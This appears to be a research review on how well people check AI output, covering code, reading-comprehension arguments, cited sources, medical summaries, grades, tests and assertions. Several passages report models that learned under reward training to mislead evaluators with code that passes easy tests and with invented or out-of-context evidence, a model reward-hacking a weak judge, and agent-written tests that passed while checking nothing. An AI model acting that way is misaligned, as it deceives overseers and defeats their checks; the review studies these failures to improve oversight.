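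In another example where scanning can mislead, customers queue for 25-ruble cinema tickets, each with a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must say whether everyone in the queue can get the right change.

For each customer, the early program looked back at the previous one or two. The first customer has nobody in front, so evaluators expected an error there and rejected the program, and Wen and colleagues agree that it would crash. The program as printed doesn't crash, because position −1 in a Python list means the last item. It treats the last person in the queue as if they were standing in front of the first. The evaluators were therefore right that the program was wrong, but not because it would crash.

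The later program made sure there was someone two places ahead before looking that far back, so it had no obvious weak spot of this kind. It passed all five of the evaluator's tests. Tracing both programs by hand gives these answers for some short queues:

| Notes in the queue | Can everyone get change? | Program before reward training | Program after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 50 | yes | yes | yes |
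| 50 | no | no | no |
| 50, 25 | no | **yes** | no |
| 25, 100 | no | no | **yes** |

The later program fails on the last queue. The clerk has 25 rubles and owes the second customer 75, but the program says there is enough change. None of the evaluator's five tests can have been this one. To find it, an evaluator only has to think of a customer who needs more change than the clerk has, and the test needs no large numbers or long list. This is one puzzle chosen for illustration, so it can't show how often such a small test would have been enough to catch a faulty program.

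### What an evaluator's verdict depends on

Wen and colleagues checked how well their two-test reward matched people's verdicts, and found a correlation of 0.59. People's verdicts correlated less strongly, at 0.49, with whether the program was correct. Two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

Whether a program passed two easy tests predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did, and somewhat better than whether the program was actually correct. The paper doesn't report whether the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is statistically significant. The correlation also doesn't prove that evaluators ran those two tests, since a program that fails an easy test often has mistakes that people can see by reading the code.

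A handful of tests can be too few even when nobody has trained a model to pass them. *OJBench* (2025), a set of programming-competition problems for AI models, reports that scores fell for every model, including strong reasoning models of the time such as o4-mini, as the number of test cases grew. With fewer tests, wrong programs had passed.

### Three minutes with a long passage

Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors.

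The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or a little under 4,000 words. Most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read that much, and evaluators used their full three minutes, so they had to rely partly on the argument or search for the relevant lines.

Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One imitated human judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

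| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

After the model was trained with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed a coin. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points respectively, while accuracy barely changed.

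After the training, the model's arguments were more persuasive. Previously, it sometimes argued for one answer and drifted into supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model was more consistent, and its invented or selectively chosen evidence was more convincing. A reviewer could quickly catch an invented quotation by searching the passage, but that search wouldn't show that a real quotation had been taken out of context.

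### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025 as a study of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was far from standard. They accept that optimising for human approval can encourage a model to mislead people, but object that this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has that effect.

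The biggest problems are in the reading task. The code gave the model only about 480 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left too little information to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. A model trained this way could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could favour arguments for sounding good but not for being true.

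Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-preference reward model. They used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. The pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared.

Missing text may not fully explain the original pattern, though. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy fell to little better than chance, yet the pattern did not return. Either the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and the researchers had too little computing time to find out which. Their summary attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information, which this result does not support.

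For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off the end of the puzzle description in about a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. That would be a more innocent explanation for why the later programs were harder to read. But they made only small checks of the programming setup and did not repeat its training, or the human study for either task.

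The December 2025 forum version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't check a long article in a short time. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length text. They still regard the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

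The reply is more convincing for programming than for reading. The original paper describes the two-test reward and explains that it came from watching evaluators, so readers could see that the training targeted people's usual checks. For reading, the critics say the paper never mentions the missing passages. Even for programming, developers don't normally use a fixed rule about two easy tests when they build a reward from human ratings. The result shows what can happen when training targets the checks people make, but it doesn't show how closely ordinary training resembles that.

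A more recent experiment avoids the missing-information problem but has no human evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question and the written solution, and could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. As training went on, the judge gave higher rewards while the share of correct answers fell from its peak of about 73%. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this, as long as the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

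This makes it more plausible that training against a weak judge produces wrong answers that the judge accepts. It can't show whether people would have accepted the same answers or what they would have tested.

The outcome of the dispute doesn't affect the pilot's count of 2.4 tests per program, because Wen and colleagues made that count before they designed the reward. It also doesn't affect the 29.6% false acceptance rate for programs from before the reward training. Experienced Python programmers approved that share of the wrong programs even though they had ten minutes, money at stake and the freedom to run any test they liked.

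## How reviewers check text, grades and advice that cannot be run

A reviewer who doubts a program can run it on an order of 50 pounds and see what it charges. Summaries, grades and advice can't be run, so the reviewer has to work out what they imply for an edge case and then find out whether that is true. Researchers have recorded how often people look at cited sources and whether they correct incorrect grades, but they know very little about which edge cases reviewers think of.

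### Four checks on one leaflet

Suppose a bank asks an AI system to describe a savings account and gets this, with a link to the account's terms:

> The account pays 5% interest a year. A deposit of £3,000 earns £180 in the first year. It suits anyone with savings to put aside.

Under the terms, the account pays 4%, and only on the first £10,000. The bank charges £20 for any withdrawal in the first 90 days. Four checks each reveal a different mistake.

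| Check | Mistake it finds | Why a glance misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited terms and find the rate | The rate is 4%, not 5% | The link works and leads to the right page |
| Recompute the figure | 5% of £3,000 is £150, not £180 | £180 is a believable amount |
| Go through the terms, looking for each condition in the leaflet | The £20 charge is missing | No sentence in the leaflet mentions withdrawals |
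| Ask what happens to a customer with £50,000 | Interest stops at £10,000 | A customer with £3,000 earns interest on all of it |

A leaflet can link to a genuine page and still misstate the rate, just as code can run without an error and still give a wrong result. The reviewer therefore has to compare the rate on the page with the rate in the leaflet. Recomputing a figure is the closest check to running code, but it tests only the arithmetic. A reviewer who uses the leaflet's incorrect rate will change £180 to £150, when the customer will actually earn £120.

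The customer with £50,000 is the edge case. The leaflet implies this person earns £2,500 a year, but the terms allow only £400. Reading all the terms would also reveal the limit, but a reviewer with this customer in mind knows what to look up. Asking the AI system about the customer is a weaker check, because the system might answer correctly even though the leaflet is still wrong.

A reviewer can miss these mistakes by never opening the terms, or by opening them and failing to tell which conditions apply. More time might help the first reviewer, but the second needs to know more about savings accounts or ask someone who does.

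### How often readers look at the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people looked at the citations in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024 they paid 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw one or five per answer. Some of those who saw citations were shown random ones taken from other participants' questions. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

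Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. About 42% of the people who saw citations did it at least once. The check is also very light. A reader might see from the address that an answer about the Moon cites a recipe site, but not whether a relevant page supports the answer.

Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. They gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or some may have become suspicious after finding an irrelevant citation, and the data fit both explanations.

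Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to make them look at references much more often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates evaluated answers from nine AI systems, with no instructions about references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The study is tiny and, like Ding and colleagues', doesn't show whether the people who looked at references were better at catching wrong answers.

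People's own accounts of checking sound more diligent than the mouse records. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. The survey and the mouse records can both be right, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

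Mouse records also miss checks that people make elsewhere. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work what they did with it and how they thought critically about it. Of these, 114 mentioned comparing the AI tool's answer with other sources, while only 23 mentioned assessing the sources it cited. One nurse checked a pamphlet that ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetes patients against her hospital's guidelines.

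The nurse's check is also the stronger one. The AI system chooses which pages to cite, so a cited page may contain the quoted sentence and still give a misleading picture. The hospital's guidelines didn't come from the chatbot and might contain something the pamphlet lacked.

Some people may assume that an answer with a high confidence rating has already been checked. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether the labels changed how much people checked.

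### References to papers that do not exist

AI writing tools sometimes invent references. Academic peer reviewers are well placed to notice, but many apparently don't look. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had growing reason to distrust citations, but checking them received little attention during review.

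*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) lists 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference where three to five experts reviewed each paper. The list contains only fakes that survived review, so it can't show what share reviewers catch. It also records only the outcome, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer looked up a reference and was fooled or never looked it up.

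It may be reasonable for reviewers not to look up references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found that about 0.14% of the references were fabricated. These were concentrated in a few papers, so most reviewers would find none however many references they checked. Even if the fabricated references were spread evenly, a reviewer who looked up ten would find one only about 1.4% of the time.

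Software can look up every reference, but its false alarms can easily outnumber the fakes. The first version of the same paper put the rate of fake references at 17%, about 120 times too high, because of errors in extracting and classifying citations. The fakes were also hard to spot because they combined details of real publications.

Checking that a cited paper exists is easier than checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because the second check requires someone to read and understand the paper.

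### What the text leaves out

Omissions like the missing exception in the contract summary also occur in medicine, where many doctors now review AI-written notes and summaries. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot.

The same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewing text can work well. Conditions were probably favourable, though, because speech recognition often puts a wrong word on the page, where a reader can see it, and a clinician who has just spoken to the patient remembers much of what the note should contain.

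A doctor who reads a summary of someone else's notes has no such memory to compare it with. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes missing information as the main problem with AI summaries of patients' records and as harder to detect than invented information. It recommends giving doctors access to the original notes so they can check the summary.

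Another way to find omissions is to compare the AI system's text with one that a person wrote independently. A Dartmouth team built a tool that does this for replies to patients' messages, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

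The comparison measures how far the drafts are from what doctors write, not how many faults a doctor would notice when reviewing one. A doctor could adapt the method by listing the two or three things a reply must cover before opening the draft. This takes much less time than writing the whole reply, and the list doesn't depend on what the draft includes.

Usage logs from clinics don't show why an AI-drafted reply went unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response, which gave people more to review. A doctor might have read an unused draft and found a mistake, or nobody might have needed it.

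### Marks that teachers could recompute

The leaflet's reviewer had to open the terms to find the right interest rate. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) put everything the reviewer needed on the screen. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

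Some teachers saw four right answers out of five, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. The rest saw only one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested grade was too lenient. The researchers also randomized whether the suggested grade appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error left, human label | Average error left, AI label |
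|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left a larger error under the AI label. The paper's estimate of the increase is 22% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 36%), after adjusting for differences such as teachers' subject and location. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The label seems to matter, but its effect is small compared with the error teachers left under either label.

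For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Teachers left more of the error uncorrected in lenient grades than in harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment with code, by contrast, programmers who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed more bugs. But their comparison group wasn't told where the code came from, whereas half of these teachers believed they were correcting a colleague. Fixing a bug also doesn't involve overruling someone's judgement of a student.

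The paper's explanation for the label effect is shaky. It attributes much of the effect to teachers thinking the AI grader was more competent, yet it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI ones for both harsh and lenient grades. Goulas and colleagues collected these ratings after the teachers had chosen their grades, and they describe the analysis as suggestive.

The experiment recorded only the final grade, not how the teachers reached it. A teacher who left the grade at 5 may not have counted the right answers, or may have counted them, worked out 8 and deferred to the suggestion anyway. The answers were already marked, which largely rules out the possibility that teachers didn't know enough to grade the exercise. In ordinary grading, teachers also have to decide whether each answer is right, so a lack of knowledge would matter more.

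### Time, trust and knowledge at work

Lee and colleagues' survey distinguishes more clearly between not checking AI output and being unable to judge it, because respondents explained in their own words why they did not think critically about it. Of the 319 respondents, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the tool, 55 thought the task was trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Respondents could mention several reasons, and the counts include only those that came to mind.

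Respondents described 936 uses of AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often they checked the output, because some respondents counted improving a prompt or changing the tone of an email as critical thinking. The odds that someone reported critical thinking were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI tool, on a five-point scale, and about a third higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating its output.

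The second result suggests that the two kinds of failure are connected, perhaps because people who doubt they could recognise a mistake see little point in looking for one. O'Brien and colleagues' survey showed no such link, but it counted specific checks on code, whereas Lee and colleagues asked about critical thinking in general.

A few of the workers described cases like the unusual customer in the bank example. One, in social care, asked whether the AI tool's suggestions would work for organisations without the money and equipment the suggestions assumed. An auditor asked whether the regulations in an AI-written summary of her past work applied in her country. Both knew from experience on the job of a case that general advice might not fit.

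Eleven respondents said that checking wasn't part of their job. One wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington write that someone with little expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that the expert who receives it then spends hours correcting it. They estimate that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%.

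Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and contact with organisations, so their account shows that this happens but not how often, and their percentages are rough. They also warn that if experts burn out and leave, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI-generated content more. The organisation could then have reviewers who can't recognise bad output even when they have enough time to check it.

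### Which findings about code carry over

Reviewers probably prefer quick checks for output that cannot be run, as they do for code. Seeing a citation and not opening it is much like running a program once and seeing no error. The mouse records support this for chatbot answers, but they come from paid participants and students whom a wrong answer would not harm. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine may check much more carefully.

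Nobody has shown that reviewers of text favour typical cases the way software testers do. It seems likely, because a reader of the bank's leaflet will more easily imagine a customer with £3,000 than one with £50,000. But a recorded click on the terms doesn't show which customer the reader had in mind, and a final grade shows even less about what the reader considered.

It is also unclear whether people who examine a specific risk catch most of the mistakes in text, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with code. Participants in that experiment who thought of the right input saw the wrong result on the screen, but a reader who thinks of the right customer still has to find and interpret the relevant clause, and may go wrong at either step. No one has tested whether seeing the results of earlier reviews helps people catch more omissions. Wen and colleagues' readers, like their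 programmers, accepted more wrong answers from the model after its reward training, but the dispute over that training is most serious for the reading task.

Researchers could fill this gap with a study based on the bank example. They could plant one mistake of each kind in a leaflet, give reviewers the terms, and record which clauses they opened and which customers they considered. This would show which reviewers failed to look because they never reached the clause about the £10,000 limit. If a reviewer read that clause and still approved the leaflet, a short question afterwards could establish whether they were unable to recognise the mistake or unwilling to object.

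## Asking reviewers to judge tests and assertions instead of code

Reviewers often fail to think of the input that would expose a defect. One proposal is to have the AI system suggest the input, so that the reviewer only has to judge the result. For example, a reviewer who would never think to try an order of exactly 50 pounds can still say what the customer should pay. Lahiri (2026) argues more generally in *Intent Formalization* that, because AI systems produce code faster than people can read it, people should review short, checkable statements of what the code ought to do, and a computer should check the code against them.

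The statements can be tests or assertions. A test covers one input, such as "delivery is free for an order of 50 pounds". An assertion can state a condition for every input, such as "delivery is free whenever the order is at least 50 pounds". Lahiri wants both, and stresses that only the user can ultimately decide whether either is right. The proposal therefore depends on how well people can judge them.

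### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The best-studied tool of this kind is TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. The user describes a function in ordinary language. A language model writes several versions of it and, separately, several tests. TiCoder then runs every test on every version. Suppose the model writes five versions of the delivery code, three with `>` and two with `>=`, and proposes three tests:

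| Proposed test | Versions that pass | Versions that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 20 pays 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An order of 50 pays 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| An order of 80 pays 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one, so it is 1 when the versions split evenly and 0 when they all agree. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test, in this case that an order of 50 is charged 4, and asks whether that is what they want. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the three versions that charge 4. If the user says yes, it discards the other two. If the user answers that the input makes no sense, as with an order of minus 10 pounds, it discards nothing.

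It repeats this with the remaining versions, up to a set number of questions. The user then gets the approved tests and the versions that are left, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

In this example, the scoring identifies the edge case without anyone naming it, because the versions agree on ordinary orders and differ only at the limit. But the method depends on the versions disagreeing. If all five used `>`, the order of 50 would score 0 like the others, and the user might never see it.

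To estimate how much users' answers to questions about tests could help, Fakhoury and colleagues took the answers from each puzzle's reference solution instead. On one collection of Python puzzles, GPT-4-32k's first code suggestion was correct 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. These figures are an upper limit for real users, because people can misread a test.

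### Fifteen programmers and two tests

In the user study, 15 programmers each did three small Python tasks. Most were PhD students, though Lahiri later called them professional developers. Each task came with five programs: four wrong ones written by GPT-3.5 and the correct solution from the puzzle collection. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct, and didn't know that one always was.

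Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant only listed the five programs. Another first asked them to accept or reject two tests, and the third showed them two inputs and asked them to supply the output.

| | List only | Accept or reject tests | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
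| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The accuracy gain was statistically clear only for accepting or rejecting tests. Both kinds of question reduced the reported load, but the differences in time could be due to chance. Each accuracy figure is based on only 15 tasks, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 44 percentage points.

The researchers also chose tests that each exposed one or two of the wrong programs, so a participant who answered correctly had three or four of the five programs left to consider. The shorter list helps a little by itself, since it raises the chance that a random guess is right from 20% to between 25% and 33%. It could help more if the tests happened to remove the most tempting mistakes. In ordinary use, the model might not produce tests this useful.

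Participants who only had to accept or reject a test judged it well. In one task, the function had to recognise two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. One proposed test treated "Hello_world" as a match, and everyone who saw the test rejected it because of the capital H.

People found it harder to supply a test's output than to judge one they were shown. Another function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the answer accepted it, but when the answer was blank, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Some of the people who accepted 0 might therefore have written 3 if asked. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that gave 3.

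If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users must be able to skip questions they are unsure about.

### Eighty-six programmers and a general condition

Results for assertions are much less encouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions. Each came with a description and an assertion about its result, written by an OpenAI model. Participants assumed the function was correct and decided whether the assertion was too. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result.

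Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. The gap shows that they weren't simply guessing, but they were inclined to accept both kinds. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

At these rates, human approval improves a set of assertions only slightly. If 10 assertions in 100 are incorrect, reviewers would accept about 5 of those and about 67 of the 90 correct ones, so about 7% of the approved assertions would be wrong. Reviewers would also reject about 23 correct assertions.

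Participants who caught an incorrect assertion averaged 123 seconds, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. The first group may have spent some of the extra time confirming a problem they had already noticed, so slowing everyone down might help less than the difference suggests.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but they gave no overall benefit, even when they described the assertion exactly. People spent about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were worse than exact ones. They reduced accuracy, and people were more confident with them than with no comment. An incomplete comment is easy to read and matches the part of the assertion it describes, which may make readers feel that they have understood the whole assertion.

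### A repeated element

The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. About 92% of participants who saw the correct assertion judged it rightly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion was:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
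```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result. The assertion goes through `l1` and keeps each value that is also in `l2` and appears exactly once in `ret`. It then sorts the kept values and checks that `ret` matches the sorted list.

Kaufman and colleagues give the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] as an input that breaks the assertion. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result, and drops the 2. This leaves [1, 1], which doesn't match [1], so the assertion raises an error.

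The mistake is hard to see because every requirement in the description has a matching phrase in the assertion. `sorted` covers the order, `value in l2` covers the shared elements, and `count(value) == 1` appears to rule out repeats. But it counts values in the result, which has no repeats, and the error comes from repeats in the first list.

The function's description also contains an example with a repeated element. The lists are [1, 4, 34, 653, 2, 5] and [5, 7, 1, 5, 653, 121], and the result is [1, 5, 653]. The assertion passes because the repeated 5 is in the second list, where it doesn't affect the result. Swapping the lists shouldn't change the answer, but the assertion then requires [1, 5, 5, 653] and fails. A reviewer who had tried the example with the lists swapped would have found the mistake.

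Judging an assertion correct also says little about which defects it will catch. This table shows what the two assertions do with three possible results for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]:

| Result | Is it right? | Correct assertion | Incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | yes | passes | **raises an error** |
| [1, 1] | no | raises an error | raises an error |
| [ ] | no | **passes** | **passes** |

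The correct assertion requires that the result is sorted, has no repeats, and contains only items found in both lists. An empty list meets all of these requirements, so a function that always returned one would pass every time. The 92% who called the assertion correct were still right, because it never rejects a good result. Lahiri describes the same gap in a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for the same problem. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that an empty result satisfied it.

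Kaufman and colleagues separately asked participants to rate how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of artificial bugs the assertion could detect.

The gap between 92% and 10% for `common` is probably partly due to chance, because it is the most extreme example of 26 functions and each assertion received about 14 judgements on average. The pattern reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one.

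### Looking for a counterexample

To find out how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The study used three functions with very large gaps between the two versions and two with small gaps. Participants compared the assertion with the description phrase by phrase, traced what it did to the data, worked through examples, or went by intuition. They used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong answers.

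Participants judged the assertion incorrect in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they worked through a counterexample, an input on which the assertion would fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it. One participant thought an assertion "doesn't look right" and then worked through an input to make sure.

So finding a failing input was usually the last step of the search. This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting good work, but it doesn't catch mistakes that look fine. The mistake in the `common` assertion only shows when someone tries a list with a repeated element, and a reviewer who waits for a suspicion has no reason to try one. Klayman and Ha's work suggests starting from the hypothesis that the assertion fails and looking for where. One participant did this with an assertion that seemed right, saying "let me think if I can break this".

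The counts probably understate how often people look for a counterexample, because Kaufman and colleagues recorded one only when the participant found an input that failed. Someone who looked and found nothing would most likely have judged the assertion correct, and so would not be among the 29 cases.

The ten participants also did better than those in the main experiment. Each saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, so the published totals imply that they caught 24 of 30 incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 5 of 20 correct ones. Participants in the main experiment caught about half of the incorrect assertions for the same five functions. Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made the ten more careful. Because the group was small, it may also just have happened to include people who were better at the task.

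### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

In TiCoder, the model writes its tests from the description and sees only an empty function. People who use coding agents often ask for tests after the code is written. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the downside of writing the code first.

The researchers had five language models write programs for three collections of Python tasks and kept faulty programs that failed no more than half of the collection's own tests. In one condition, the model wrote tests in the same conversation in which it had produced the faulty program. In the other, it wrote tests in a new conversation, with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of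 the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%.

The faulty program is part of the text that the model continues, so a condition like `> 50` in the code can lead the model to write a test in which an order of 50 is charged 4. Tests written from both the description and the code detected, on average, only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Instructing the models to reason step by step or to verify the tests didn't close the gap either.

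Test count and line coverage were misleading signs of a thorough test suite. With a verification step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code. Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than the others, even though in many cases they reached it less often. This suggests that the other tests often used an input that could reveal the fault but expected the wrong answer, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected answers directly.

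People may be more likely to notice a wrong test if it fails. In the experiment with AI-assisted testers in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, 158 tests failed on a version of the program without planted defects. A researcher inspected each one and found that some had expected results that contradicted the documentation. A wrong test that agrees with wrong code passes, so no failure prompts anyone to inspect it. For this reason, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected results against the specification or with developers.

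A reviewer who reads "an order of 50 pays 4" and compares it with the shop's terms can still catch the mistake. That comparison is what TiCoder asks for, and the AI system has supplied an input that exposes the mistake, even though its answer was wrong. Reviewers don't get this chance if they see only that all the tests passed, or if they leave the edge cases to the agent, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did.

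Even tests written first missed three quarters of the faults. But the faults were deliberately harder than average, and most of the models were smaller, cheaper ones, so today's best models may do better.

### A suite of 1,221 tests

A test can also be correct but check almost nothing. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a list of features and then into tests before they wrote any code, so mistakes in the code could not have carried over into the tests.

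One of the programs was `less`, which shows a long text file one screen at a time. The agents' version accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them. Four rounds of auditing by other agents missed the mistake, and so did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. According to Shafique and colleagues, some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. A similar test of the delivery code would enter a discount voucher and pass if the checkout page loaded.

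The agents' version of `make`, a program that builds other software from its source code, passed all of their tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, and adding them took about another week.

Approving tests one at a time would not have revealed either problem. "The program accepts this option" is true, and a reviewer who checks it against the manual should approve it. But no test checks what the option does. Like the missing exception in the contract summary, this is an omission, so the reviewer sees no false statement to reject. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the manual and look for a test of each effect.

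Judging tests also takes time. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment took roughly 100 seconds per assertion. At that pace, 1,221 tests would take 34 hours. Most tests are probably quicker to judge than an assertion, but few people would read them all carefully. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that sorts tests by how strongly they exercise a feature, so people don't mistake the weak ones for evidence.

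In fuzzing tests, the programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so. But fuzzing detects crashes and hangs, so it would not catch a program that silently ignores an option.

### One example or a general rule

The 84% in the TiCoder study is the share of tasks in which people judged the tests correctly and then picked the right program. It isn't directly comparable to the 49% for incorrect assertions, which is the share of wrong assertions that people caught. Still, everyone who saw the "Hello_world" test rejected it, while about half the judgements of incorrect assertions were wrong. There is also a good reason why a test might be easier to judge than an assertion.

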